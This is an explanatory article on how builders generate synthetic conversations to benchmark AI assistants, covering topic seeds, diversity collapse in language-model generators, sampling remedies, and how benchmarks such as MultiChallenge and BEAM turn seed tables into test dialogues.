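# Generating synthetic conversations to test AI assistants: topic seeds, seed rotation and the risk of narrow diversity

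## What is a synthetic test conversation, and what is a seed?

A synthetic test conversation is a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant, written in whole or in part by a language model and used to score how an assistant handles it. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test items on which developers compare models) consist of such dialogues. The assistant under test is the model whose replies the benchmark scores. The generator is the model that writes the conversation or the plan for it. Builders usually give the generator a seed, which is a piece of content used to steer one conversation, such as a topic, a subtopic or a persona (a short description of the user).

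A seed might have food as its topic and cooking for someone with a dietary restriction as its subtopic. It might describe a user planning an evening with a girlfriend who has a nut allergy, with a note that the allergy should come up early and matter late. A generator could turn this seed into an example conversation from *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). The user is in a hurry and wants a restaurant for tonight. When the assistant asks for details, the user says that they are in downtown Chicago and both love Italian food, and mentions in passing that she has nut allergies. The assistant lists some restaurants. The user then asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home, with all the ingredients. This last message doesn't mention nuts, so an assistant that has lost track of the allergy may well suggest something with almonds. The response is scored on one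 yes-or-no question: does any of the recipes contain nuts?

Replacing the allergy with a religious fast, or the desserts with a week of packed lunches, turns the same plan into a different test. Builders keep such entries in a seed table, a list of topics and their subtopics, and use a rotation rule to choose the next one.

### Why builders generate conversations instead of collecting them

The most obvious reason to generate test conversations is that they cost less than conversations with people. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, paid 107 crowdworkers $20 an hour to hold and rate 909 conversations with nine language models, which cost about $10,000 in total, or roughly $11 a conversation. Evaluating assistants with simulated users cost them less than 3% as much. Generating the text alone, with no one responding to it, costs even less. Stolte and Fetzer (2026), in *Generating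 Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, report a cost of under one cent per conversation. Human evaluations are also hard to repeat, because, as Dou and colleagues note, a second round with different participants is not directly comparable with the first. Soudani, Petcu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation*, add that crowdsourcing adapts poorly to new domains, and most poorly to specialised fields and low-resource languages.

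In some fields, real conversations exist but nobody is allowed to share them. Stolte and Fetzer work on German medical consultations about HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, where a clinician asks about partners, practices and symptoms and fills in a form. Their dataset contains no real patient data. Even for ordinary chatbot use, *DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists privacy as one of the obstacles to assembling large public collections of conversations.

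Control over what a conversation contains matters at least as much. A collected conversation contains whatever its user happened to say, and a builder could read thousands of real chats before finding one in which an allergy comes up early and affects a request several turns later. For *AMemGym*, a test of long-term memory, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) first pick a question, then list the facts about the user that would change the answer and decide how those facts change over the months of the simulated user's life. They write the messages that reveal those facts last.

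The same procedure sets the correct answer in advance. A language model writes one answer for each combination of the relevant facts, and Cheng and colleagues accept it only if a language model can then recover that combination from the question and answer alone. On a sample of 100 questions, the answers agreed with two human annotators at rates of 0.96 and 0.94, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.92. Stolte and Fetzer get their labels more directly, by generating the filled-in medical form first and then the dialogue from it. If a field is marked "not discussed", the generator must keep that subject out of the conversation.

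An answer fixed in advance is correct only if the dialogue conveys the facts behind it. Cheng and colleagues had people check this on 200 user messages, which scored 99.1% on average. Synthetic user messages have a worse record on realism. Dou and colleagues found that language models playing users wrote too much and too politely.

### Three forms of test conversation

In a one-pass dialogue, the generator writes both sides of the whole conversation in response to a single prompt. The assistant under test takes no part, so testers can only give it a task based on the finished text. Stolte and Fetzer, for example, have a model fill in the medical form from the transcript.

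Dialogues generated in a single pass are cheaper but tend to sound artificial. De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025), in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, took 100 summarised job histories as seeds and generated four job interviews from each. Two came from a single prompt, and two came from an interviewer agent and a candidate agent that took turns, each with its own prompt. A judge model then compared the interviews in pairs and picked the one less likely to be AI-generated. With Llama 3.3 as both writer and judge, the two-agent interviews won 81% of their comparisons and the single-prompt ones 8%. The two-agent method used about six times as many tokens (the word fragments providers bill for), because it sends the whole conversation to the model again for each new utterance. No people judged the interviews, so the result shows only which ones look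 more human to a language model.

A fixed history ends with a user turn, and the assistant under test writes the next reply. The nut-allergy conversation has this form. Some builders produce fixed histories from templates. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), a program fills the blanks in a conversation template with values from a database, and a language model paraphrases the template for variety. Every assistant gets the same history, and there is only one reply to grade. But the assistant under test did not write the earlier assistant turns, so one that would have asked about allergies before naming any restaurant has no chance to do so.

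Cheng and colleagues measured how much this matters for memory by scoring assistants in live conversations and again on frozen conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. Nine of the ten memory setups (ways of storing and retrieving earlier messages) running on the same underlying model changed rank, and the best in live testing fell to fourth. Six of eight language models without such a setup kept their ranks. Many of the memory setups scored within two or three hundredths of a point of one another, so some of these changes may be noise. But the contrast makes sense, because what a memory system stores depends on what its own assistant said and asked, and a conversation held by a different assistant is a poor substitute.

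A live exchange replaces the script with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and responds to the assistant turn by turn. As Dou and colleagues describe it, the simulator's message depends on the user's writing style, the conversation so far and the information the simulator has about the user's situation. The assistant's reply depends on its own information, the same conversation and the new message. The two must have different information, or the assistant could finish the task without the conversation. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), for example, the assistant is never given the persona, and the simulator is never given the hidden answers or the grading criteria.

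The price is that no two assistants face quite the same test. Run live, the nut-allergy seed puts the allergy in the simulator's private notes. An assistant that asks about dietary needs hears of it at once; with another, the talk may drift to wine and never reach dessert. Builders therefore pin down what they can:

- Cheng and colleagues write the opening message of each session beforehand and forbid the simulator to give away any tracked fact in its follow-ups, so that the information reaches every assistant in the same words.
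- In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulator is always Claude Sonnet 5 with the same prompt templates and settings, and a conversation lasts at most six turns.

The forms can also be combined. A builder can run a live exchange between two models, stop it at a user turn and save it as a fixed history. The *MultiChallenge* histories began this way, and people then edited them.

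### Three uses of the word "seed"

In the content sense, a seed tells the generator what to write about, and it can take many forms. De Baer and colleagues use a summarised job history, and Zhu and colleagues use the opening of a real chat between a person and a chatbot. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) is a tool in which one model probes another for bad behaviour. Each of the 181 "seed instructions" in its library describes one scenario for the probing model to act out.

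A random seed is a number that starts a random generator, so that a program makes the same random choices each time it runs with that number. Unlike a topic seed, it has no subject matter. Stolte and Fetzer use both kinds of seed. Their program draws a persona, a conversational style and other settings for each dialogue, and it computes a separate random seed for each dialogue from one root number and the dialogue's position in the list. If a run crashes after dialogue 211, they can restart at 212 without redoing the earlier dialogues.

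The remaining sense of "seed", a configuration file for a whole evaluation, is the most likely to cause confusion. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Bloom*, a tool that generates tests for a behaviour the researcher specifies. Their seed file contains the description of the behaviour, example transcripts, the choice of models and other parameters, and they ask users to cite it with every result. Yet running *Bloom* twice with the same seed produces different scenarios and transcripts, whereas a programmer would expect a random seed to reproduce the same output. Anthropic has since combined *Bloom* with Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian Labs' documentation for *Petri Bloom* uses "seed" for the configuration and "sample seeds" for single scenarios, so both senses now appear on one page. It is safest to use "seed" alone for content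 and to write "random seed" or "seed configuration" in full for the other senses.

### Diversity, coverage and intended range

The intended range of a benchmark is the set of user situations its builder wants it to represent. Coverage is the share of those situations that appear in at least one conversation. Diversity is how much the benchmark's conversations differ from one another, regardless of the intended range.

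Suppose a builder wants to test a cooking assistant on ten dietary situations, including nut allergy, lactose intolerance, diabetes and kosher cooking. The builder generates 200 conversations with varied users: students, grandmothers and line cooks, some curt and some rambling, who want soups, wedding cakes and camping food. But all 200 concern allergies and intolerances, which make up four of the ten situations, so diversity is high while coverage is 40%. An assistant that recommends syrup-soaked cake to diabetics would lose no points, because none of the conversations involve diabetes. The builder could just as easily get full coverage with almost no diversity by copying one script ten times and changing only the name of the condition.

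Both are properties of the finished conversations, and a rich seed table does not guarantee either. The medical form that Stolte and Fetzer use allows about 8.56 × 10¹⁹ combinations, counting only the fields with a fixed list of values. They treat such numbers as an upper bound on variety, because changing a fact in the record may not make the conversation feel different.

### From rules to language models

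Developers were generating dialogues from seeds before language models could write them. In *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play*, Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2018) generated training data for assistants that book restaurant tables and cinema tickets. Their program picked a user profile and a goal at random. A rule-based user bot and a rule-based system bot then exchanged moves such as "inform" and "request" until they met the goal or ran out of turns. Templates turned the moves into stilted English ("Book movie with name is Inside Out and date is tomorrow"), which crowdworkers reworded into something a person might type. Because the meaning stayed the same, most of the labels carried over without further work. In *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*, Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019) scaled the method up to over 16,000 dialogues in 16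 domains. Their user bot starts each conversation "seeded with a scenario", a sequence of up to five tasks, and they wrote more than 200 scenarios for the training set.

Shah and colleagues listed diversity and coverage of expected user behaviour as separate goals. To test for better coverage, however, they counted distinct pairs of consecutive moves and found 0.26 per turn, against 0.10 in an older set of restaurant dialogues. This is evidence of diversity, but it cannot show which expected behaviours never occur. They also concede that a simulator produces only the flows its designers built into it.

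Language models were then used to generate the wording and, in many systems, the flow of the conversation as well. Zhu and colleagues describe early examples of both main methods: SODA, which used GPT-3.5 to expand entries from a knowledge graph into short stories and then into whole chats, and PersonaChatGen, in which two copies of GPT-3 with different personas took turns talking. Without hand-written rules listing what could happen in a conversation, variety depended on what the model tended to generate, which is narrow. Stolte and Fetzer report that a language model asked simply for a realistic conversation based on a record produces small variations of a single conversation, a tendency known as diversity collapse.

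## Why does a model asked for varied conversations keep writing similar ones?

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The token probabilities determine how likely each possible answer is, and for most open-ended requests a few typical answers account for most of the total probability.

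Suppose a builder asks for a conversation in which someone with a dietary restriction wants a recipe. The model might write about a nut allergy 50% of the time, a gluten intolerance 30% and a vegan diet 15%, with fifty rarer restrictions sharing the last 5% equally. About 100 of 200 conversations would involve a nut allergy. Kidney disease, one of the fifty rarer restrictions, has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each conversation, so there is about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that it appears in none of the 200.

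Using separate calls doesn't correct this, because each call starts from the same prompt and includes nothing from the earlier ones. A nut allergy is as likely on the hundredth call as on the first, whereas a person writing the same set would notice the repetition after ten nut allergies and choose something else.

### How training narrows the choice

After learning from a large body of text, most chat models go through preference optimisation. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises research finding that annotators tend to favour the answer that was already more probable before this training, even when both are equally correct. This tendency, called typicality bias, sharpens the distribution of answers. If training squared every probability in the cooking example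 and rescaled the results, nut allergies would rise from 50% to 69%, and kidney disease would fall from one in a thousand to about one in 360,000.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that traced the narrowing to direct preference optimisation, a common method of learning from comparisons, whereas training on example answers preserved diversity. After direct preference optimisation, repeated answers to the same question all had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark. This is better evidence that answers narrowed than that the narrowing did harm, because TruthfulQA asks factual questions, for which consistent answers are often desirable.

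Preference optimisation is only part of the explanation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work in which some model families lost most of their diversity earlier, while learning from example answers. For some combinations of model and dataset, the outputs were more varied than the target. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, note that even models without this later training lean towards 37 when asked for a random number between 1 and 100, as people do.

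### How similar the answers are

The best-known measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave models 100 open-ended requests from real chats, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. The main results cover 25 models. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two such lists is close to 1 when the texts have similar content.

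In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models asked for a motto for a self-help page both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." A builder who adds a second generator from another company may therefore gain less variety than expected.

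Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone even when their ideas differ. They therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggested.

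Counting ideas directly shows the repetition more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers, 80.5% used a river, compared with 90.2% in the original paper's data. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so this may partly reflect how people write, but nobody has measured how often people would choose it. Either way, the repetition is a problem for a builder who needs fifty different metaphors.

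When the prompt gives no topic, models differ more from one another. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models openings such as "Actually," and collected 256,000 continuations. Over half of what the GPT-OSS models wrote was about programming or mathematics, while the Llama models' largest category was literature, at 9.1%. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, although its scores on law benchmarks are not necessarily worse than those of other models. So a topic can be missing from generated conversations even when the generator could handle it well. The percentages don't carry over directly to a generator in ordinary use, because Kwon and Zou left out the usual chat formatting. With it, models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss.

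### What happens when the generator picks the topic

Li and Gupta (2026), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Task-Specific Conversations?*, tested which subtopics a model picks within a fixed general field, using dialogues between a business adviser and an entrepreneur. In one condition, the prompt gave only a brief background for the entrepreneur. In the other, it gave one of 800 detailed profiles, along with settings such as the entrepreneur's prior knowledge and decision-making style. Li and Gupta merged similar topics by hand, then counted them and calculated their entropy, which is higher when conversations are spread more evenly over more topics.

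| Generator | Topics, brief background | Entropy | Topics, detailed profile | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33 | 2.88 | 154 | 5.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18 | 2.20 | 143 | 5.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 2.51 | 141 | 5.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | 2.76 | 140 | 4.58 |
| o3 | 27 | 2.49 | 136 | 4.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 1.01 | 84 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 0.81 | 5 | 0.89 |

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common topics that would produce the same entropy. With detailed profiles, this number is about 40 for o4-mini but only 22 for o3, although the two models covered a similar number of topics. Many of o3's topics must therefore have come up only rarely.

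Most models improved greatly with the profiles. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which still produced only five topics when given profiles of 800 different people. Because the profiles came with other settings, the other models' gains can't be credited to the background alone.

Models also favoured some topics over others. Li and Gupta found that models asked for food business ideas often defaulted to vegan or health-conscious ones, whatever the prompt specified. They give no count, but they attribute this to a bias from training towards "safe" or socially desirable suggestions. In a cooking benchmark, the same bias could mean that few users want to deep-fry something.

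*LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) gives the simulated user a history as well as an identity. A language model first writes a pool of possible users, each with a role, an intention and a problem. The chosen user then takes a series of actions, partly in response to web pages, and remembers them when talking to the assistant. The average cosine similarity between dialogues was 0.827 with this method, compared with 0.921 when two models talked with no identity or actions assigned.

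A separate test on a single scenario added the parts one at a time:

| What the simulated user receives | Mean similarity | Highest similarity | Distinct topics | Most dialogues on one topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 0.921 | 1.00 | 65 | 10 |
| Scenario and identity | 0.830 | 0.986 | 75 | 7 |
| Scenario, identity and actions | 0.813 | 0.946 | 83 | 4 |

When every dialogue is about the same task, such as claiming travel expenses, similarity is high from the start, and how high depends on the embedding model. A mean of 0.921 therefore doesn't show that the dialogues were 92% the same. It also can't be compared with the 0.8 in *Artificial Hivemind*, because Zhu and Yang used a different embedding model from Jiang and colleagues. The mean can show how similarity changes when other conditions stay equal, and here the identity accounts for most of the change. The highest similarity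 is easier to interpret, because it shows that at least two of the dialogues generated without an identity were identical.

### Temperature and the instruction to be diverse

The obvious technical remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the program draws tokens. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At a temperature of 2, a token that was 81 times as likely as another becomes only 9 times as likely.

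Raising the temperature has a drawback because it affects every token. Only a few tokens determine that a conversation will be about kidney disease, and hundreds more have to form sensible sentences about it. A temperature high enough to make rare topics common also produces a lot of nonsense.

Geng and colleagues measured how temperature affects the variety of GPT-OSS-120B's responses. Their score is roughly the number of clearly different responses that pass a quality check. For ordinary chat requests, the score was 2.41 at a temperature of 1. The best score at higher temperatures was 3.46, at a temperature of 3 with sampling limited to the 20 most likely tokens. The same setting cut the score for stories from 5.25 to 0.44 because so few stories still passed the quality check. They could not run the test on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 because neither lets users change the temperature when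 its reasoning mode is on.

Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which excludes tokens that are much less likely than the top one. Fewer answers were near-copies, but 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p's failure is weak evidence about other remedies, because human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity.

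Instructing the model to be varied has a different weakness. The instruction is the same in every call, so the model can respond with the same "unusual" idea each time. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, prompted DeepSeek-R1 to be diverse and collected eight answers to each question. On average, only 4.70 of the eight were distinct. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the average to 5.57, and rewording the question for each call instead increased it to 5.63.

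More elaborate instructions also had mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to think of the metaphor that most models would choose and then avoid it. Among the answers whose idea could be identified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. Embedding-based measures of variety rose sharply, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Much of the added variety may have been in wording.

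### Where the randomness comes from

Misaki and Akiba prompt the model to produce its own randomness by writing a random string, then using that string to choose an answer. Suppose the string is "k7Q" and there are ten dietary situations, numbered 0 to 9. The standard character codes for k, 7 and Q are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by ten leaves a remainder of 3, so the model writes about situation 3.

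This works because small biases in the characters tend to cancel out in the sum. Misaki and Akiba prove that, if the characters are independent and most are not heavily skewed, the choice gets closer to even as the string gets longer. When GPT-4o was told to answer "heads" 30% of the time and "tails" 70%, its answers were as far from the target as those of a model that always answers "tails". Using the random string reduced the deviation by 92%. On the open-ended questions, DeepSeek-R1's distinct answers rose from 4.70 to 6.19 out of eight.

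The method works only if the model follows the procedure correctly. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong, and a larger one may take a shortcut by using only the first character, which is often the same. For open-ended questions, the model also has to come up with the ten situations.

Geng and colleagues compared several such methods on the same requests. The table gives their results for Claude Opus 4.8 with 256 responses per request. Chat and story scores use different scales, so they can only be compared within a column.

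| Method | Chat | Stories | Stories passing the quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt each time | 1.84 | 5.53 | 79.5% |
| Random string added to the prompt | 2.89 | 6.14 | 97.0% |
| Several responses per call, with probabilities | 4.10 | 6.91 | 46.8% |
| Random persona added to the prompt | 5.54 | 8.37 | 83.8% |
| List of different responses in one call | 7.87 | 5.65 | 19.0% |
| Model lists options, a random generator picks | 13.12 | 11.84 | 97.8% |

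The random string here came from outside the model, so this isn't a direct test of Misaki and Akiba's version. The result does suggest that content matters, because personas drawn from a large set prepared in advance steered all four models in the full comparison further than meaningless characters did, in both chat and stories.

Asking for a list of responses in one call avoids the problem of separate calls, because the model can see its earlier responses when it writes the next one. This worked well for short chat answers, but fewer than one in five stories passed the quality check. A test conversation is long, like a story, so a builder would probably do better to ask for a list of topics than a list of finished conversations.

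The last row shows Geng and colleagues' own method. The model first lists the decisions that will shape the text. For a cooking conversation, these might be the dietary restriction, the occasion and what the user has in the kitchen. It then lists options for the first decision, and an ordinary random number generator picks one. The model lists options for the next decision based on that pick, and the process repeats until the plan is complete. Then the model writes the text. This takes several calls per text, and on chat requests 79.5% of responses passed the quality check, compared with 94.8% for plain prompting.

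Their most useful experiment for someone designing a benchmark had Claude Opus 4.8 choose "at random" from its own list, instead of using a random generator. The chat score fell from 10.61 to 5.34. The options were produced in the same way, but the model kept choosing from the middle of the list. When the random generator still made the choices but made each one independently of the others, the score fell less, to 7.96.

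Across five sizes of Qwen 3.5, the models that followed instructions better gave more varied chat answers with external choice, but less varied ones when simply prompted repeatedly. With the randomness in token selection switched off, GPT-OSS-120B still kept 95% of its chat score with external choice, but lost 38% with the list method. These experiments used single responses, so the size of the gain may differ in multi-turn conversations.

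A larger supply of topics has a similar effect. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) controlled the diversity of generated stories by changing how many seed topics they drew from. They also point out that the link between temperature and diversity applies to repeated generations from the same prompt, and seeds mostly avoid that repetition. But on a statistical measure of distance, their most varied set was further from the real stories than their least varied one. They also had a language model write the topics, as Geng and colleagues did with the options. A random generator can pick evenly from such a list, but if the model never lists kidney disease, no conversation will be about it unless the builder adds it.

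## How does a table of topics and subtopics become a set of conversations?

The nut-allergy conversation comes from *MultiChallenge*, a benchmark with unusually complete documentation. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues released it in January 2025 with its seed table, the prompts for the models that wrote the conversations, and an example of the plans those models produced, so readers can follow a row of the table most of the way to a finished test.

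*MultiChallenge* tests four skills, and each has its own list of topics and subtopics:

- Instruction retention means keeping to an instruction from the first message, such as never recommending films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18.
- Inference memory means using a fact that the user mentioned earlier, such as the allergy.
- Version editing means revising a document several times with a user who may go back to an earlier version.
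- Self-coherence means standing by earlier statements when the user casually contradicts them.

These five rows, with shortened descriptions, show the format:

| Skill | Topic | Subtopic | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version editing | Planning and strategy | Budgets | Improve a personal or business budget |
| Instruction retention | Challenging formats | Poetic response | Answer in rhyme, haiku or metaphor throughout |
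| Inference memory | Personal preference | Dietary restrictions | Remember a restriction when suggesting food |
| Inference memory | Tasks and reminders | Reminder modification | Recall the context of a reminder that the user wants to change |
| Self-coherence | Mathematical coherence | Unit conversions | Use the same conversion factors every time |

### From a row to a finished conversation

Each conversation starts from a row of the table, a persona from PersonaHub (a large public collection of personas), and a description of the skill, with criteria for passing and failing and examples of failures. A language model called the planner receives all three. Its prompt casts it as a "vulnerability researcher" posing as an ordinary user. The planner writes a blueprint that sets out what the user will bring up in each turn and where the assistant is likely to fail. It doesn't write the messages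 themselves.

In the published example, the user is a travel blogger upset about the closure of a favourite restaurant. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues don't say which row of the table the example came from, but it fits "Reminder modification". In the first blueprint, the blogger tells the assistant about La Petite Table in Marseille and asks for a reminder to write a blog post about it on November 10th. The conversation then turns to other subjects, including a second restaurant. Near the end, without repeating the details, the blogger asks the assistant to change the reminder so that the post covers both restaurants. The assistant fails if it confuses the restaurants or forgets the date.

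A user simulator turns the blueprint into messages, and a model chosen at random for each conversation writes the replies. The six possible models are GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B. Using several models keeps the conversations from exploiting the weaknesses of just one.

The planner revises the blueprint as the conversation goes on. In the Marseille example, the assistant handled the opening well, so the planner made the rest harder. It changed the date to "three weeks from today", which the assistant would have to work out, and replaced the second restaurant with a street market and a cooking class. The blogger would now set two reminders for the same day and later ask to merge them. The same row and persona could therefore lead to quite different conversations depending on which model replied. The planner ends and saves the conversation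 if it detects a failure, and the system discards any conversation that reaches the turn limit without one.

People then check that each saved conversation tests the intended skill, sounds natural and makes at least three of the six models fail. They edit or discard those that fall short, and a separate group of reviewers checks the results twice. Editing a generated conversation took an average of 73.6 minutes, about half the 154.4 minutes needed to write one from scratch. At that rate, the 273 conversations in the benchmark would have taken about 335 hours to edit. The final texts were on average 74.5% similar to the models' drafts, measured by character changes, so people rewrote a good deal.

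### How many conversations each row supports

Counting the rows and comparing them with the final set shows how unevenly the four lists are used:

| Skill | Topics | Subtopics | Conversations | Conversations per subtopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version editing | 10 | 39 | 41 | 1.1 |
| Instruction retention | 5 | 12 | 69 | 5.8 |
| Inference memory | 13 | 39 | 113 | 2.9 |
| Self-coherence | 12 | 36 | 50 | 1.4 |
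| All | 40 | 126 | 273 | 2.2 |

Version editing has barely one conversation per subtopic. Even if every row made it into the final set, the evidence on how well an assistant edits budgets, for example, would typically be a single conversation. Each version-editing conversation also affects the overall score more than a conversation testing any other skill, because the overall score is the plain average of the four skill scores. Its effect is nearly three times that of an inference-memory conversation.

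A seed doesn't always determine which skill a conversation tests. The percentages reported for the original six models match slightly different totals: 70 conversations for instruction retention, 118 for inference memory, 41 for version editing and 44 for self-coherence. At least six conversations therefore seem to have changed category at some point.

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 41.4%, and GPT-4o scored 12.5%. In a later update, Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, reported 65.67% for Gemini 3 Pro, 63.41% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 58.97% for Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking. These models date from late 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Scale Labs had introduced a new judge and revised the dataset. The best score for version editing was 57.5%. With only 41 conversations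 in the original list, each one is worth 2.4 percentage points of that score.

### Subjects and behaviours

Some rows name a subject, such as "Dietary restrictions", which roughly defines what the generator should write about. Others name a behaviour to test, such as "Poetic response". These specify what the assistant must keep doing, for example replying in haikus, but leave the subject of the conversation open.

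All 12 instruction-retention rows name behaviours, so a builder could use every one and still produce 69 conversations about the same subject. Any variety of subject has to come from the personas or the generator. Li and Gupta's business dialogues showed how narrow a generator's range of subjects can be, and that detailed profiles helped most models but not all.

The other lists mix subtopics that specify a subject with subtopics that don't. In self-coherence, "Historical dates" limits the conversation to history, while "Step by step instructions" could be about assembling a wardrobe or filing a patent. Most version-editing rows name a kind of document but not its content, so a budget could be for a wedding or a bakery. The total of 126 subtopics is therefore a poor guide to how many subjects the benchmark includes.

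Putting behaviours and subjects in separate columns solves much of this problem. *EvolMem* (Shen, Pei and colleagues, 2026) does something similar to test memory across several chat sessions. Each seed pairs a set of topics with a task category, which targets a memory ability such as retrieving a fact or keeping up a habit the user has established. The topics include history, diet and meeting schedules. For each topic, a planner writes five outlines, each covering at least five sessions and ending with a question, a reference answer and a checklist for grading. Three other calls, each to a different language model, expand outlines into dialogues. With this structure, a builder can count the conversations for each pairing and see which pairings are missing.

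Even with a well-organised table, the conversations depend heavily on the generator. Shen and colleagues ranked seven models separately on the dialogues from each generator. The ranking on DeepSeek-V3.2's dialogues had a correlation of 0.90 with the overall ranking, but the ranking on GPT-4.1's had a correlation of only 0.05. They attribute the difference to the generators' styles and to the topics that remained after they filtered out easy dialogues. Those topics still overlapped by 83.5%, so style may have mattered more. With only seven models, a few close scores can change such a correlation considerably. Still, the same table may produce a different test when the generator changes.

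### Expanding one seed into a long conversation

A subtopic and a persona are enough to generate a *MultiChallenge* conversation, which averages five turns. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) needed much more than that for BEAM, a benchmark of 100 conversations ranging from about 128,000 to 10 million tokens. The longest have 7,757 turns on average. Each conversation comes with 20 questions that test what an assistant remembers.

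The system builds each conversation step by step from a seed. One seed has the title "Cooking for Special Diets and Allergies", a theme and a list of subtopics. The system adds a user profile, a network of relatives and friends, and a start and end date. A language model then proposes 15 to 20 aspects of the user's life that can change over time, such as goals or relationships. It uses all this to write a plan divided into dated stages, each with a fixed number of bullet points. For the cooking seed, the user might learn of a milk allergy in March, cook for a vegan niece in April and find out in June that the allergy was a misdiagnosis.

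A second pass adds three bullet points to every stage: a contradiction, an updated fact and an instruction that the assistant must keep following. When Tavakoli and colleagues tried to include these in the first pass, the plans were worse. They also found that a model repeated itself when it wrote all the user messages for a stage at once, so they gave it a few bullet points at a time. Another model writes the assistant's replies. The simulated user answers the assistant's questions and sometimes asks follow-up questions.

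A 10-million-token conversation needs ten connected plans, each with its own seed. Tavakoli and colleagues create these seeds in two ways. The first continues the user's life beyond the original topic, for example with a job search after a trip abroad. The second divides the topic into parts: three seeds might cover preparations for the trip, five the trip and two the time afterwards. Each seed is limited to a particular subject and period to prevent repetition. In the second method, the planner also receives the later seeds, so the user can book tickets for the right dates.

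This detail makes each conversation rich, but it doesn't necessarily make the users different from one another. Tavakoli and colleagues report 8,008 possible user profiles, the number of ways to choose six of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. A language model blends the six types into one description. Two randomly chosen profiles share more than two types on average, and blending probably evens out much of what made each type distinctive.

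Long conversations also limit the number of subjects. Across BEAM's 19 domains, 18 titles are about coding and 17 about mathematics, while cooking has five and philosophy two. Every special diet has to fit under the one title about diets and allergies. People can check only samples of such long texts. The annotators read 25 turns at the start, 25 in the middle, 25 near the end and a few in between, then gave the conversations an average of 4.57 out of 5 for realism.

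### Where the rows come from

The easiest way to fill a seed table is to ask a language model. Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking While Speaking* to train voice assistants in which a small model keeps talking while a larger one works out the answer. Their conversations are for training rather than benchmarking, but the seeding works the same way. A model wrote about 1,000 seeds for each of six domains, including medicine, education and customer service. The researchers then froze the lists and generated one conversation from each seed. One seed is a question about how to get better at setting goals and following through on them. Another describes an X-ray technologist telling a patient to hold their breath.

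Freezing the list lets people read it before any conversations are generated, and lets later runs use the same seeds. But 1,000 different lines per domain didn't produce enough variety. Srinivas and colleagues describe the resulting dialogues as similar in style and full of opinions and advice, with too few bookings, queries and confirmations of transactions. A model asked for conversation topics apparently produces requests for advice more readily than tasks such as changing a train ticket. They made up the shortage with existing dialogues from the collection by Rastogi and colleagues, which covers 26 services, including banks, buses and restaurants.

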